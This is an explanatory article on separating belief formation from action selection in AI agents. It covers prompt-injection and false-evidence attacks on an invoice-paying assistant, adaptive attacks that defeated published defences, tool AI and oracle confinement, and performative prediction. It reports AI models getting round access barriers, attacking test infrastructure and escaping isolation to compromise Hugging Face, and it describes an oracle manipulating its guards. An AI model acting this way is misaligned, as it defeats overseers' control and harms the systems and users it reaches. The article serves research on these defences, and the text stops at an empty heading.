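# Separating belief formation from action selection in AI agents

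## What it means to separate an agent's beliefs from its actions

An AI agent is a program that pursues a task by taking actions, such as sending an email, editing a file or paying a bill. It has to work out what is true (which email contains the invoice, how much the user owes, whether the sender is genuine) and choose what to do. In most current agents, one large language model does both.

Separating belief formation from action selection means giving the two jobs to different components. One component, the assessor, takes in evidence and reports what is true or likely. The other, the actor, chooses actions and has permission to carry them out. Designers hope that the component most exposed to strangers' text will have no power to act on it, and that people can check its reports before the actor does anything. Researchers arrived at such designs for two different reasons. Some wanted very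 capable future systems to answer questions without pursuing goals of their own. Others, working in security, wanted to stop a stranger's email from steering an assistant with access to a bank account.

### The agent loop

Suppose a user tells an email assistant to find a supplier's invoice in the inbox and pay it. The assistant can search, read and send mail, and make bank transfers. The inbox contains the real invoice and two emails from an attacker. One orders the assistant to forward all of the user's mail to an outside address. The other looks like a routine note from the supplier and gives no orders, but it contains a false account number.

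*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides how such an assistant works into six steps. The agent receives a system prompt from its developer and a request from its user. It may then fetch documents from a database and write out some reasoning. Next, the language model generates a tool call, which is a request to run a named function with particular values, such as a mail search for the word "invoice". Ordinary software runs the function. The result goes back into the context window, the text the model takes as input, and the cycle starts again.

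After a few rounds, the assistant's context window holds the developer's instructions, the user's request, the search results and the full text of all three emails. The model computes its next tool call from all of this. Separators mark the source of each part, but they are only more text in the same sequence. Wang and colleagues point out that language-model agents lack the isolated channels that conventional programs have for different kinds of input.

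Databases once had a similar weakness. An attacker could type a command into a web form, and the database would run it. Engineers largely fixed this with prepared statements, which send the command and the typed-in values separately so that a value cannot run as a command. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by security researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, draws this comparison and notes that language models themselves have no such separation, because they receive trusted and untrusted text as a single stream of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes.

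Whatever changes the agent's beliefs can also change its actions. If an email changes what the model believes a supplier's account number is, the next transfer goes to a different account, and an email that changes what it believes the user wants can change which function it calls.

Engineers can't simply forbid this, because much of an agent's usefulness depends on it. Wang and colleagues call tasks "context-dependent" when the agent must choose its next action based on what it finds along the way, such as when it follows a configuration file or an "if this, then that" instruction. Paying an invoice is such a task, because the user has not told the assistant the amount or the account number, and may not know them.

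### Beliefs and goals on paper

Decision theory, the formal study of choice, keeps the two jobs apart in its most basic formula. For each available action *a*, the agent lists the possible outcomes *o*. It multiplies the probability of each outcome, given the action, by the outcome's utility, a number for how good that outcome is. It adds up the products and picks the action with the highest total:

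EU(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) × U(o)

The probabilities P carry the agent's beliefs, and the utilities U carry its goals.

In the invoice case, suppose the assistant has found the false account number and can either pay into it or ask the user first. Paying the real supplier has a utility of 10, paying a thief has a utility of −1,000, and asking has a utility of 8, because it takes a minute of the user's time. If the assistant assigns a probability of 0.98 to the account being genuine, the expected utility of paying is 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 1,000 = −10.2, so it should ask. A follow-up email on a good copy of the supplier's letterhead then raises the probability to 0.999. Paying now has an expected utility of 8.99, which is higher than 8, so the assistant pays the thief even though the attacker hasn't changed its goals.

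The formula can describe an agent whose single network computes everything at once, even if nothing in the network corresponds to P or U, provided that the agent's choices are reasonably consistent. But the same choice fits more than one combination of probabilities and utilities. Suppose an assistant gives fraud a probability of 0.2 instead of 0.02, but assigns a utility of −100 to fraud and 12.25 to a correct payment. The expected utility of paying is again −10.2, so an observer can't tell from this choice whether the agent considers fraud improbable and terrible or fairly probable and merely bad. Watching more choices helps only if one assumes that the utilities stay fixed from one situation to the next.

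To check an agent's beliefs without guessing at its goals, an overseer needs a component that reports those beliefs separately. Distinguishing beliefs from action selection only in theory doesn't provide one.

### Four things a design can separate

"Separate" can mean several things in an actual system, and designs that go by similar names often differ in which of them they do.

A design can give the components different **inputs**. For example, the component that chooses the steps of the invoice task might never receive the text of an email. It can give them different **permissions**, so that the component that reads the emails has no function for sending mail or money. It can give them different **training objectives**, with one trained for accuracy and the other for completing tasks. It can also give them different **weights**, the learned numbers that determine how a network behaves.

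Two parts of an agent can have separate inputs, permissions or weights, and any of these separations can occur without the others. A developer can run two copies of one model, letting the first read emails but use no tools, and the second use tools but read no emails. The copies have different inputs and permissions but the same weights, so a sentence that fools one will probably fool the other if it reaches it. Two networks with different weights offer little protection if both read the whole inbox and can make transfers.

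| Family of designs | What it relies on separating | What it can leave joined |
|---|---|---|
| Tool AI, which works out and displays options but leaves every action to a person, and oracles, whose only output is answers | What the system may do | Training may still reward the system for the effects of its answers |
| Predictors trained to have no stake in outcomes | What developers train the predictor for | Someone else must still limit who acts on the predictions, and how |
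| Agents that plan before they read | What the planning component sees | Values from the emails still end up inside the planned actions |
| Pairs of models, in which one reads untrusted content without tools and the other plans without seeing that content | What each component sees and what it may do | The two are often copies with the same weights |
| Gates, which allow or block each proposed action before it runs | What the actor may do without approval; different weights help if the gate is itself a model | The actor's own beliefs and choices stay in one network |

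None of the families relies on separate weights alone. The training row also differs in kind from most of the others, because it is much harder to confirm what a network has learned from its training than to read a program and confirm that a component has no function for sending money.

### Three dangers

The first planted email is a case of **prompt injection**, in which a model follows instructions in untrusted content (text or images that neither the user nor the developer wrote) as if its user had given them. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections*, a guide for the public, compares the technique to phishing that targets the model instead of a person. The guide warns against broad orders such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", which make it easier for hidden instructions to take effect. The order to pay one invoice is much narrower, but the assistant still has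 to open emails to carry it out. In the formula, the injection replaces the user's wishes with the attacker's.

The second email is **false evidence**. It gives no instruction, but it makes the assessor believe something untrue. A model that ignored every order in every email would still be exposed to it, because the user wanted the assistant to take details like account numbers from the inbox. Even a perfect equivalent of the database engineers' prepared statements would pass the number along as ordinary data. Wang and colleagues found that most existing benchmarks specify the whole task in the user's prompt, which makes defences that discard what the agent reads look more useful than they would be for a task like this one.

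The remaining danger can arise without an attacker, because an agent may have **goals of its own**, or at least habits from training that have the same effect in practice. If developers reward an assistant for finishing tasks, and the bank's software refuses the transfer, the assistant may look for a way around the refusal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with its September model, describes several tests of this sort. In one, the models met a barrier, such as an access-denied error, during an office task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get past the barrier in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. The stakes were mostly low, and the test left out the outer safeguards that might have stopped such attempts. In another, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard hacking exercises and planted a second prize in the surrounding test equipment, which the models were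 not supposed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that equipment 55.4% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

The improvement from one model to the next is large, but OpenAI cautions that the zero comes from two planted services in an unusual setting and does not show that the model would respect every limit elsewhere. In July 2026, OpenAI agents did exceed their limits when they broke out of their isolation during an internal evaluation and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

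A given separation may protect well against one danger and not at all against another. Hiding the emails from the component that plans helps against the order to forward all mail, but not if the planner itself has a bad objective. Limits on actions cover more dangers because they apply equally whether the cause is manipulation, error or a bad objective. This is a large part of the case in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* for enforcing rules outside the model. But somebody has to write the rules, and a rule that lets the assistant pay suppliers' invoices may well let it pay this one into the wrong account.

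### How well undivided agents resist injection

The case for dividing an agent depends partly on how well an undivided one can resist attacks. Researchers have now measured resistance to prompt injection many times, and the 2025 results looked very bad.

Much of that evidence comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2024. In it, an agent carries out office tasks with simulated tools such as email, chat and banking, while text planted in the tools' results is meant to divert it to an attacker's task. The benchmark measures how many of the user's tasks the agent completes and the attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's aim.

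Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Most were defences against prompt injection, and the rest were against jailbreaks, in which the attacker is the user trying to get around the developer's rules. Reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the 12, but these figures generally came from tests using static attacks, which are fixed lists of known attack texts, or generic automated attacks. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which change in response to the particular defence. One method had a language model propose attack texts, scored the results and trained the model further on the scores. Another generated variations of the texts that came closest to working. The study also included a competition with more than 500 human participants.

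More than 90% of attacks succeeded against most of the defences. Two of the defences change the prompt: spotlighting marks off the trusted text with special separators, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. On AgentDojo, static attacks succeeded against these as little as 1% of the time, and adaptive attacks more than 95% of the time. Against a model whose developers had trained it to resist injection, the success rate rose from 2% with static attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. Of the four filters that scan text for signs of an attack, three let through over 90% of attacks, and the best let through 71%.

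MELON, another defence, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless summarising task. If the same tool calls appear again, they must have come from the untrusted text. Attackers who knew about this added a line telling the model to ignore the planted instructions whenever it was only summarising, and they succeeded 95% of the time. Nasr and colleagues compared people with the automated search on a subset of the tests. The search succeeded in 69% of cases, and the human participants, taken together, succeeded in all of them.

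These attackers had a great deal of computing power and, when they attacked the filters, could see the filter's confidence score after each try. A stranger sending an email would lack these advantages, but computer security normally assumes attackers this strong. All of the injection defences also share a design feature relevant to their failures, which is that the model doing the task still reads the attacker's text unless a filter catches it first.

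Some of the winning texts also fall between injection and false evidence. One told a calendar assistant that a new company policy required it to log every rescheduled meeting by deleting a certain file. This is an order, but it works by creating a false belief about company policy, so a filter that looks for suspicious commands has little to detect.

Models have improved much since then. The usual tests come from Gray Swan AI, a security firm that runs public contests in attacking agents. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), whose co-authors include staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the American and British governments' AI institutes, report on one such contest. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, on a Gray Swan benchmark, a single strong attack on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. The success rate rose to 33.6% within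 ten attempts and 63% within a hundred. Opus 4.5 was the best of its generation, and some rivals reached 92%.

The setting affects whether an attack succeeds about as much as the model does. VentureBeat reported that 200 attacks on the successor model, Opus 4.6 (February 2026), all failed in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical screen, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with extra safeguards.

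By the second half of 2026, prompt injection success rates were far lower. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Anthropic found no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, and a 2.0% success rate within 15 attempts on a Gray Swan test, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. On a set of 1,810 Gray Swan attacks, OpenAI measured an 8.5% success rate within 15 attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies may not have used the same set of attacks, so these figures shouldn't be used to rank the models. In OpenAI's internal tests of injection through outside content, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, compared with 96.23% for its predecessor.

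If 99.79% of attempts fail and each attempt is independent, an attacker would get through within 15 attempts about 3% of the time, and within 1,000 attempts about 88% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, however. The same calculation for Opus 4.5 predicts 99% within a hundred attempts, but the measured figure was 63%, presumably because some situations are nearly immune and others are weak. The calculation therefore probably overstates how often blind repetition succeeds, though an attacker who learns from each failure could do better.

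The new figures may also be a best case. OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker, and also uses GPT-Red in its internal injection tests. The Gray Swan attacks came from contests held in the first half of 2026, before Astra's release, so for Astra they are static attacks, the kind of test that misled people in 2025. If each of the 129 browser scenarios counts as one independent trial, zero successes is still compatible with a true success rate of a little over 2%. Still, every test that compares one generation with the next shows improvement. Astra also held up better than earlier models in OpenAI's tests with adaptive attackers, which probe the model and adjust to its answers, but those tests covered jailbreaks and not injection through outside content.

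A low rate can also be serious for an agent with broad permissions. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes an experiment on Vendy, an agent that ran a vending machine in an OpenAI office. GPT-Red got it to offer an item worth more than $100 for 50 cents and to cancel another customer's order. If Vendy had needed someone's approval to change a price, the same attack would have done much less harm.

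People who work on these systems disagree about where to put most of the effort. OpenAI calls the alignment of the model the primary lever against misbehaviour, with monitoring as a further layer. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that engineers should treat the model as an untrusted component, however well it behaves, and that determined attackers will always get past defences inside the model. The 2026 figures make that "always" look less certain than it did a year earlier, at least for ordinary attackers with a handful of tries. But those figures come from tests of whether planted instructions can redirect an agent. For the invoice assistant, they apply only to the email that orders it to forward the mail, since the email with the false account number contains no instructions.

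## Systems that only advise: tool AI and oracles

The simplest way to keep a misled assistant from paying a thief is to give it no access to the bank. It can still search the inbox, compare the emails and display an amount and an account number, but the user decides whether to make the transfer. An instruction hidden in an email can then change what the assistant displays but can't make it forward any mail. The user may still copy the false account number into the payment form, so the protection depends on how well the user can judge the advice.

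The main arguments for and against such systems date from 2012 and were about hypothetical machines far more powerful than an email assistant.

### Karnofsky's two procedures

Holden Karnofsky was then co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities. People kept asking GiveWell to assess the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute's staff expected that someone would eventually build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they meant a machine vastly more intelligent than people. They expected the machine to reshape the world to maximise a utility function, and they wanted to work out beforehand which utility function would be safe.

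In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) declined to recommend the institute as a charity. He put the chance of disaster above 90% even if 100 of the world's most capable people had checked an AI's utility function, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way. He also thought the institute had neglected tool AI, which he considered safer.

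His example was Google Maps. The program scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. The scores don't depend on whether the user follows the advice, so the program has no incentive to deceive anyone.

Karnofsky distinguished a tool from an agent by writing each as a short procedure. Both first calculate which action A would maximise a parameter P, given a data set D. The agent then executes A, whereas the tool summarises the calculation for a person, including what A is, what it would probably cause along the way, and which other actions would also score well.

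In the invoice case, D is the inbox and P might be the chance that the right supplier gets the right amount. An agent sends the money to the account that scores best. It may also have computed a runner-up, but it shows the user neither. A tool shows the user both, and a user who sees two account numbers for one supplier has a reason to call the supplier.

Karnofsky thought that tools should be the default picture of how AGI would work. He argued that practically all existing software could run as tools, including programs that people knew as agents. IBM's Watson answered questions aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could as easily have displayed its top candidate answers with a score for each. He also suspected, without much confidence, that intelligence always involves listing possible actions and scoring them before doing any of them. If programmers can find the point where the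 scoring ends, they can replace the instructions for acting with instructions for displaying the scored actions.

A powerful tool would also let developers experiment before building an agent with a particular goal. They could run the system as a tool and read what it would have done as an agent.

Karnofsky responded to three objections he had already heard. The first was that a tool needs data, and collecting data is itself a kind of action. He answered that the tool could take its data as fixed, or use a few safe methods of looking things up, and recommend further collection to its users. They could drop particular steps of human review once those steps had proved reliable. The second objection was that AGI would come from a program rewriting its own code, which would inevitably produce an agent. Karnofsky doubted both claims, and suggested that a self-improvement process could stop after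 a set number of rounds and deliver a better tool. The third was that people would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He replied that anyone so reckless would be unlikely to use the institute's safety theory either, so the remedy was security against such people.

### Yudkowsky's reply

In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, examined pseudocode that Karnofsky had written in an earlier conversation with Jaan Tallinn. The program goes through all possible actions, predicts each outcome from the data, scores it with a function built from the user's request, and reports the highest-scoring action. Yudkowsky counted four parts that nobody knew how to build: one to understand what the user wants, one to predict consequences, one to find good plans without trying every possibility, and one to explain the result. An agent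 needs nearly all of the same parts, so he expected a tool to have most of an agent's safety problems.

He illustrated the planning part with Rubik's Cube. Anyone can check what a given sequence of turns does to the cube, but it took researchers 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce an algorithm that solves every position in 20 or fewer. A program can't try every plan for an open-ended problem, so it has to use shortcuts, and its answer will depend on them as well as on P. A program that solves such problems better than people do would have to invent new methods, as the cube researchers did.

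Yudkowsky had made a broader version of this argument in an earlier essay, quoted by Karnofsky in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. He argued that even a machine that only answers questions must decide what to learn and how to think, and that doing this well already takes powerful optimisation. Karnofsky found the argument vague and pointed out that ordinary software often optimises and then just displays the result. That seems a fair but limited answer. A powerful search for the shortest route isn't dangerous, so to judge whether a system is dangerous we need to know what its search is for, as well as that it runs one.

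Yudkowsky's point that people may be unable to check a tool's advice is harder to answer. If Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, recommends a pawn move and its user asks why, the true answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence for a cancer-curing protein, people may be unable to confirm even that the protein will fold as predicted. After a dozen such answers, the user is taking the tool's advice on faith, and the user's decision whether to act on it no longer filters out much bad advice.

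One obvious fix, requiring plans that people can understand, makes the program choose its explanations partly by predicting their effect on the user's beliefs. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that there is no cure and death is certain. The patient despairs and commits suicide, so the disease is gone, the treatment cost nothing and the prediction was correct. Researchers later studied the hazard of such self-fulfilling predictions separately. Other scoring rules fail differently. A program scored on its own measure of how well things turn out might tell the user something false that leads to a high-scoring result, and one scored on the user's happiness might recommend drugs.

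Yudkowsky also disputed that tools were the natural default. Computers reallocate memory, cars apply stability control, and factory robots move without waiting for human approval. Trading programs place orders within microseconds. People notice the software that displays things to them, but most software acts on its own, because human advice is usually too slow or adds too little. Leading AI researchers, such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, had not settled on tool AI as the obvious answer to the dangers of AI either.

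### Choosing a plan and choosing what to tell people

Much of this disagreement turns on what the program is selecting. In Karnofsky's design, it selects a plan:

a* = argmaxₐ P(a)

Here *a* ranges over the available actions, P(a) is the score the action would get if someone carried it out, and "argmax" means the option with the highest score. A fixed routine then displays a*. The program that worried Yudkowsky selects a message:

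m* = argmaxₘ E[U | the user reads m]

Now *m* ranges over everything the program could display, and the program picks the message with the best expected consequences, as measured by U. It will display a misleading message if that message has the highest expected U. The first formula does not select messages for their effect on the reader.

Karnofsky defended this version in a comment under Yudkowsky's reply. His test case was AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. Developers would use a program to compute AIXI's best policy, print it in readable form and answer questions about its effects. The program would do all this by fixed methods that don't aim at any result. If the policy looked dangerous, the developers would adjust the program and try again. They would carry out a policy only once it looked safe, using some means other than the program.

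Yudkowsky objected that there might be nothing to print. AIXI predicts what it will observe by combining a vast number of programs, and none of them has to represent the world in terms people would recognise, so a fixed routine couldn't find the part that stood for a person or a house. Karnofsky replied that he couldn't make sense of a dump of Google Maps' calculations either, yet its developers had built a usable map. Yudkowsky's counterexample was the winning entry in Netflix's film recommendation contest. It blended 107 algorithms, and he thought people would find it much harder to work out why it recommended a film.

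Today's language models look more like the Netflix entry. When a chat model explains its advice, the explanation is usually more text from the same network, not a separate routine's readout of the calculation. Developers also train chat models partly on people's ratings of their answers, which rewards messages for the reactions they get. This is far from a machine that plans how to deceive its users, but it is closer to the second formula than to the fixed display Karnofsky had in mind.

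Armstrong (2012) argued in *Tools versus agents* that a very capable tool's plans would be hard to understand even if the tool displayed them with perfect honesty. A plan would be a long series of steps, such as funding a certain laboratory and sending a certain email to a politician, rather than a stated outcome like "kill all humans" or "cure all diseases". Users would therefore have to rely on a summary, and Armstrong considered summarising well to be nearly the whole problem. The tool method can't solve it, because people can't compare two summaries of a plan without knowing what the plan really does.

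Armstrong then asked which plans would score well if the tool predicted how people would respond. A plan that kills people one after another would score badly, because its users would notice and stop. High scores would go to plans that people never want to stop, or can't stop by the time they want to. Some of those would be good plans, but others would be attractive only until it was too late to stop them. Many plans would also work better with the tool's further help, so plans that led people to consult it again would score higher. Armstrong concluded that a superintelligent tool was slightly safer than an agent, but not by much.

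Commenters made two reasonable replies. One pointed out that requiring human acceptance also rules out terrible plans, since nobody would agree to them. Another thought that Armstrong had assumed an opaque machine making enormous chains of inference, whereas Karnofsky probably meant something more transparent and less powerful. Armstrong's scenario is far-fetched for route planning or invoices, but it becomes more plausible as plans get longer and harder to check. Yudkowsky acknowledged that he hadn't made much progress in saying precisely what is gained when a person approves a machine's suggestion.

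### Confining an oracle

An oracle also only advises. The term overlaps with "tool", since someone who asks either system what to do gets a plan. Karnofsky distinguished his tool, which had no desires, from the oracles in the discussions he had read, which had utility functions. Those oracles were either dangerous agents locked in a box or agents carefully designed to want to answer helpfully. Work on oracles therefore deals with a case that he hoped to avoid, in which the machine may have goals and its operators must limit what it can do to pursue them.

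The standard analysis is *Thinking inside the box* (2012), by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom. According to the summary by Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) in *Alignment of Language Agents*, the paper assumes an oracle that is at least as intelligent as a person, runs on hardware in one place, can be reset by its operators, and gets background information through a module it can read but not alter. Sarma and Hay (2017) list five of the proposed control methods in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*.

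Two of these concern physical access. Operators can lock up the hardware and make sure that the oracle controls no machinery or other means of affecting the world directly. Both are ordinary engineering, and people can inspect them without understanding how the oracle produces its answers, but they don't restrict what those answers contain.

Operators can also restrict the answers, for example to "yes" or "no". Each such answer carries one bit of information, which leaves little room for persuasion. But a yes-or-no oracle can't explain its answers or propose something its users hadn't thought of. The limit also weakens with use, since 20 yes-or-no answers can pick out one option from about a million.

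Resetting the oracle after each question prevents it from building a relationship with a user or spreading a scheme over many conversations. It also means that the user must supply earlier answers again to ask follow-up questions that depend on them. The reset clears only the oracle's memory, so a user shaken by one answer will still be shaken when asking the next question.

The fifth method is to run the oracle inside a simulated world and watch how it behaves. This can reveal bad behaviour before it does harm, provided the oracle behaves the same way outside the simulation.

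In a passage that Sarma and Hay quote, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom argue that everyone is vulnerable to social engineering by an advanced oracle. It could offer a selfish guard riches and appeal to a well-meaning one by promising a world without poverty, war or disease. It could also find each person's weaknesses, exploit rivalries between institutions, and make releasing it look like the moral choice. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that an oracle may be safer than an unrestricted AI but is still dangerous. They recommend sensible physical controls and more research on how to understand and shape an oracle's motivations.

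The danger is much smaller when someone can check an answer without trusting its source. Sarma and Hay proposed mathematics as a field where this is possible. Computer algebra systems, which solve equations and manipulate formulas, already serve as simple oracles, but they have known flaws. Proof assistants verify each step of an argument from stated axioms. Developers could combine the two to build a mathematical oracle whose answers come with proofs that a separate program can check.

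A commenter on Armstrong's post had suggested an even more isolated version, which would receive only axioms, a statement to prove or disprove, its own source code and a description of the computer it runs on, and would reset after each problem. Another commenter objected that such a machine would be of limited use until it knew about physics, and could become dangerous once it knew enough about people. Most everyday tasks have no equivalent of a proof checker. Whether an account belongs to a supplier is a fact about the world, so the user has to confirm it through a channel the attacker doesn't control.

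### What became of the forecast

The first widely used general-purpose AI systems fit Karnofsky's default picture in that they only gave advice. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, produced text for people to read and couldn't send an email or buy anything.

In April 2023, the forum discussion *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* asked who had been right. One participant credited Karnofsky with more or less foreseeing generative AI, but thought the writer Gwern was winning in the end with the prediction, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that agents would prove more capable and more valuable. Developers were already turning chat models into agents as fast as they could. Elsewhere, another reader of the 2012 debate thought both sides had been fairly wrong, because the new systems were much more general than believers in tool AI would have predicted but also surprisingly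 lacking in agency.

By 2026 that last observation was out of date, because agents could write and run code and operate graphical interfaces. Some commenters in the 2012 thread on Karnofsky's objection had expected this. One pointed to trading algorithms, autopilots and other machines that people already trusted to act, and predicted that tools wouldn't stay just tools for long. Another noted that anyone with the technology for a tool AGI would also have the technology for an agent.

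Turning an adviser into an agent proved technically easy. A chat model outputs text, so the system is an adviser if a person reads the text and an agent if ordinary software runs it as a tool call. Karnofsky was right that developers can swap the last step of the procedure, though chat models don't work through an explicit list of scored actions as he had imagined. But the swap works in both directions, and there was far more money in adding the ability to act than in leaving it out. Kenton and colleagues, then at DeepMind, had noted in 2021 that restricting a system to text makes it easier to control, but that someone could simply connect its output to physical equipment.

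In the escape scenario from the oracle literature, careful operators guard the machine, and it has to talk one of them into giving it more access. In practice, AI systems did not need to escape, because companies offered the access as a product feature and customers asked for more of it. Karnofsky had expected that anyone who released an AGI as an agent to gain power would be knowingly defying conventional wisdom about safety. Today's agents fall short of the AGI he had in mind, but the companies that build them sell them openly as ordinary office software.

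Some of the fears on the other side look exaggerated too. A participant in the 2023 discussion recalled a 2017 thought experiment about a machine told to fill a cauldron, which was meant to show how hard it is to give an AI even a simple goal safely. ChatGPT usually interpreted such requests sensibly. Understanding what the user wants, one of the four parts that Yudkowsky thought nobody knew how to build, has proved easier to build than he suggested. The participant added that this was no reason to be complacent about deception or power-seeking.

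Later events support Karnofsky's claim that a tool is safer than an agent built on the same model. The OpenAI agents that compromised Hugging Face in July 2026 did so by running commands. A model that could only answer questions could have described such an attack, but a person would have had to carry it out.

Advice-only systems are still available, since the same models still answer questions in a chat window. Their main drawback is the human time they require. Checking the recommendation for one invoice and making the payment might take two minutes. At that rate, 200 invoices a day would take more than six and a half hours of someone's time, and a person approving the two-hundredth payment is unlikely to check the account number as closely as they did for the first.

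## Predictions that change what they predict

An assessor with no access to the bank can still change what happens, because people act on its answers. Suppose the user is about to pay a supplier in advance and asks how likely the supplier is to go bankrupt within the year. The assessor says bankruptcy is very likely, so the user and other customers who got the same answer cancel their orders, and the supplier runs out of money. The answer was accurate, but a more optimistic answer might have been accurate too.

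A performative prediction changes the probability of what it predicts once people act on it. Economists and sociologists were debating such forecasts long before computers made them. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces the machine-learning research to a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues and gives everyday examples. If a navigation app sends everyone leaving a concert down the same side road, that road becomes slow. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. Some American school districts predict which students may not graduate so that they can help them, and each student they help to graduate makes the prediction look wrong.

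The school districts, like most people who ask for forecasts, want their predictions to have an effect. This influence becomes a safety problem when several answers would each come true if given, and the assessor has to pick one.

### Several answers can be right

Let g(p) be the probability of an event after the assessor has announced the probability p. The answer is self-consistent if it still holds once people have heard it:

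P(event | p is announced) = g(p) = p

In the supplier's case, suppose that g(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p. The supplier has a 30% chance of failing if the assessor announces no risk, and each 10 percentage points of announced risk add 5 points of real risk. If the assessor announces 0.4, the true figure becomes 0.5, so the answer was too low, while announcing 0.8 makes the true figure 0.7, so that answer was too high. Only 0.6 is self-consistent, because announcing it makes the true figure 0.6.

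*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) sets out when such answers exist. If g is continuous (has no sudden jumps), at least one exists. If a change in the announcement always moves the true probability by less than some fixed fraction of that change, exactly one exists.

If the probability of an event jumps as the forecast changes, there may be no accurate forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes a government that imposes social distancing whenever the forecast probability of a Covid-19 wave exceeds one half. The wave always comes unless there is distancing, which always prevents it. A forecast above one half therefore makes the probability of a wave zero, and any other forecast makes it one, so no forecast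 is accurate.

Strong reactions can also produce several self-consistent answers. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer as well, and it will affect how much money they put in and how hard everyone works. Heitzig's reaction function is equivalent to

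g(p) = p − (25/36)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9)(3p + 1)

The subtracted term is zero at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, so if the oracle announces any of these values, the true chance will match it. But 0.8 is unstable, because a small error in the announcement moves the true chance even further from 0.8. Announcing 0.75 produces a true chance of about 0.74, and announcing 0.85 produces about 0.855. Near 0.1 and 0.9, the true chance moves back towards those values.

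The founder asked a factual question, but the facts don't determine which of the three numbers the oracle should give her. Announcing 0.1 in effect helps to close the company, and announcing 0.9 helps to fund it, yet either forecast can be defended afterwards as accurate. Any rule for picking one of the three is therefore a decision about her future, even if nobody intended the oracle to make decisions. Heitzig worries that a capable system could learn to use this freedom to bring about outcomes it favours.

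### What a score for accuracy rewards

Developers usually train and judge forecasters with a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives the best expected score to an honest forecast as long as the forecast can't affect the outcome. A common one, the Brier score, penalises the squared gap between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

For a self-consistent answer p, the expected Brier penalty is p(1 − p). In the founder's case, that is 0.09 for an answer of 0.1 or 0.9, and 0.16 for 0.8. An oracle scored this way has a reason to avoid 0.8, because near-certain outcomes are easier to predict, but no reason to prefer a thriving company to a failed one.

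The best-scoring forecast may be inaccurate. If the assessor accurately announces a 0.6 probability that the supplier will go bankrupt, its expected penalty is 0.24. If it announces that bankruptcy is certain, the true probability rises to 0.8, but the expected penalty falls to 0.20. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, for smooth scoring rules and a broad class of randomly drawn reactions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of exactly 0 or 1. In their simulations with five possible outcomes and 948 random reactions, the best-scoring forecasts missed the resulting probabilities by an average distance of 0.10.

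These results assume a predictor that takes the effects of its answer into account when choosing it. Ordinary supervised learning doesn't directly reward this, because the training examples are historical and the predictor's outputs can't change them. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* that a system trained this way keeps answering as if its answers had no effect, even when people later act on them.

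*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists ways the problem could still arise. A network might learn to search through possible answers and compare their expected scores. Developers or market competition might select the models whose forecasts came true most often. A model trained only on historical data might behave differently once it recognised that it could influence the result. Developers might also build powerful models by some method other than today's gradual adjustment of weights. These are possibilities without measured rates, but the second requires nothing unusual, since companies naturally keep the forecaster with the best record.

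Developers can also repeatedly retrain a model on what happened after its last announced predictions, treating those outcomes as fixed each time. Under suitable conditions, the model settles on a self-consistent prediction. Oesterheld and colleagues think this could be safer because nothing optimises which self-consistent prediction it reaches. In the founder's case, a model that starts at 0.4 drifts down to 0.1, and one that starts at 0.85 drifts up to 0.9. Retraining this way removes the hidden incentive, but the founder's prospects then depend on where the model happened to start.

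### Asking what follows from each response

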